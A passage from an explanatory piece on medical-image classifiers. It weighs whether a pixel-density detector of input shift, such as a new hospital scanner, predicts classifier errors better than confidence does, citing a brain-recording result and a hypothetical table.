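The experiment could show whether a detector built for one definition also serves another, but a hospital would still have to decide whether it wants alerts about a new scanner. If a density on pixels predicted the classifier's errors better than confidence did, even someone who cares only about errors would have a reason to use it. Bomatter and Gouk found one such result in brain recordings, where a test on the input caught faults that the classifier's confidence missed. If the pixel detector mostly flagged correct diagnoses from the new scanner, as in the invented table, its alarms would be useful for maintaining equipment but a poor reason to withhold a diagnosis.
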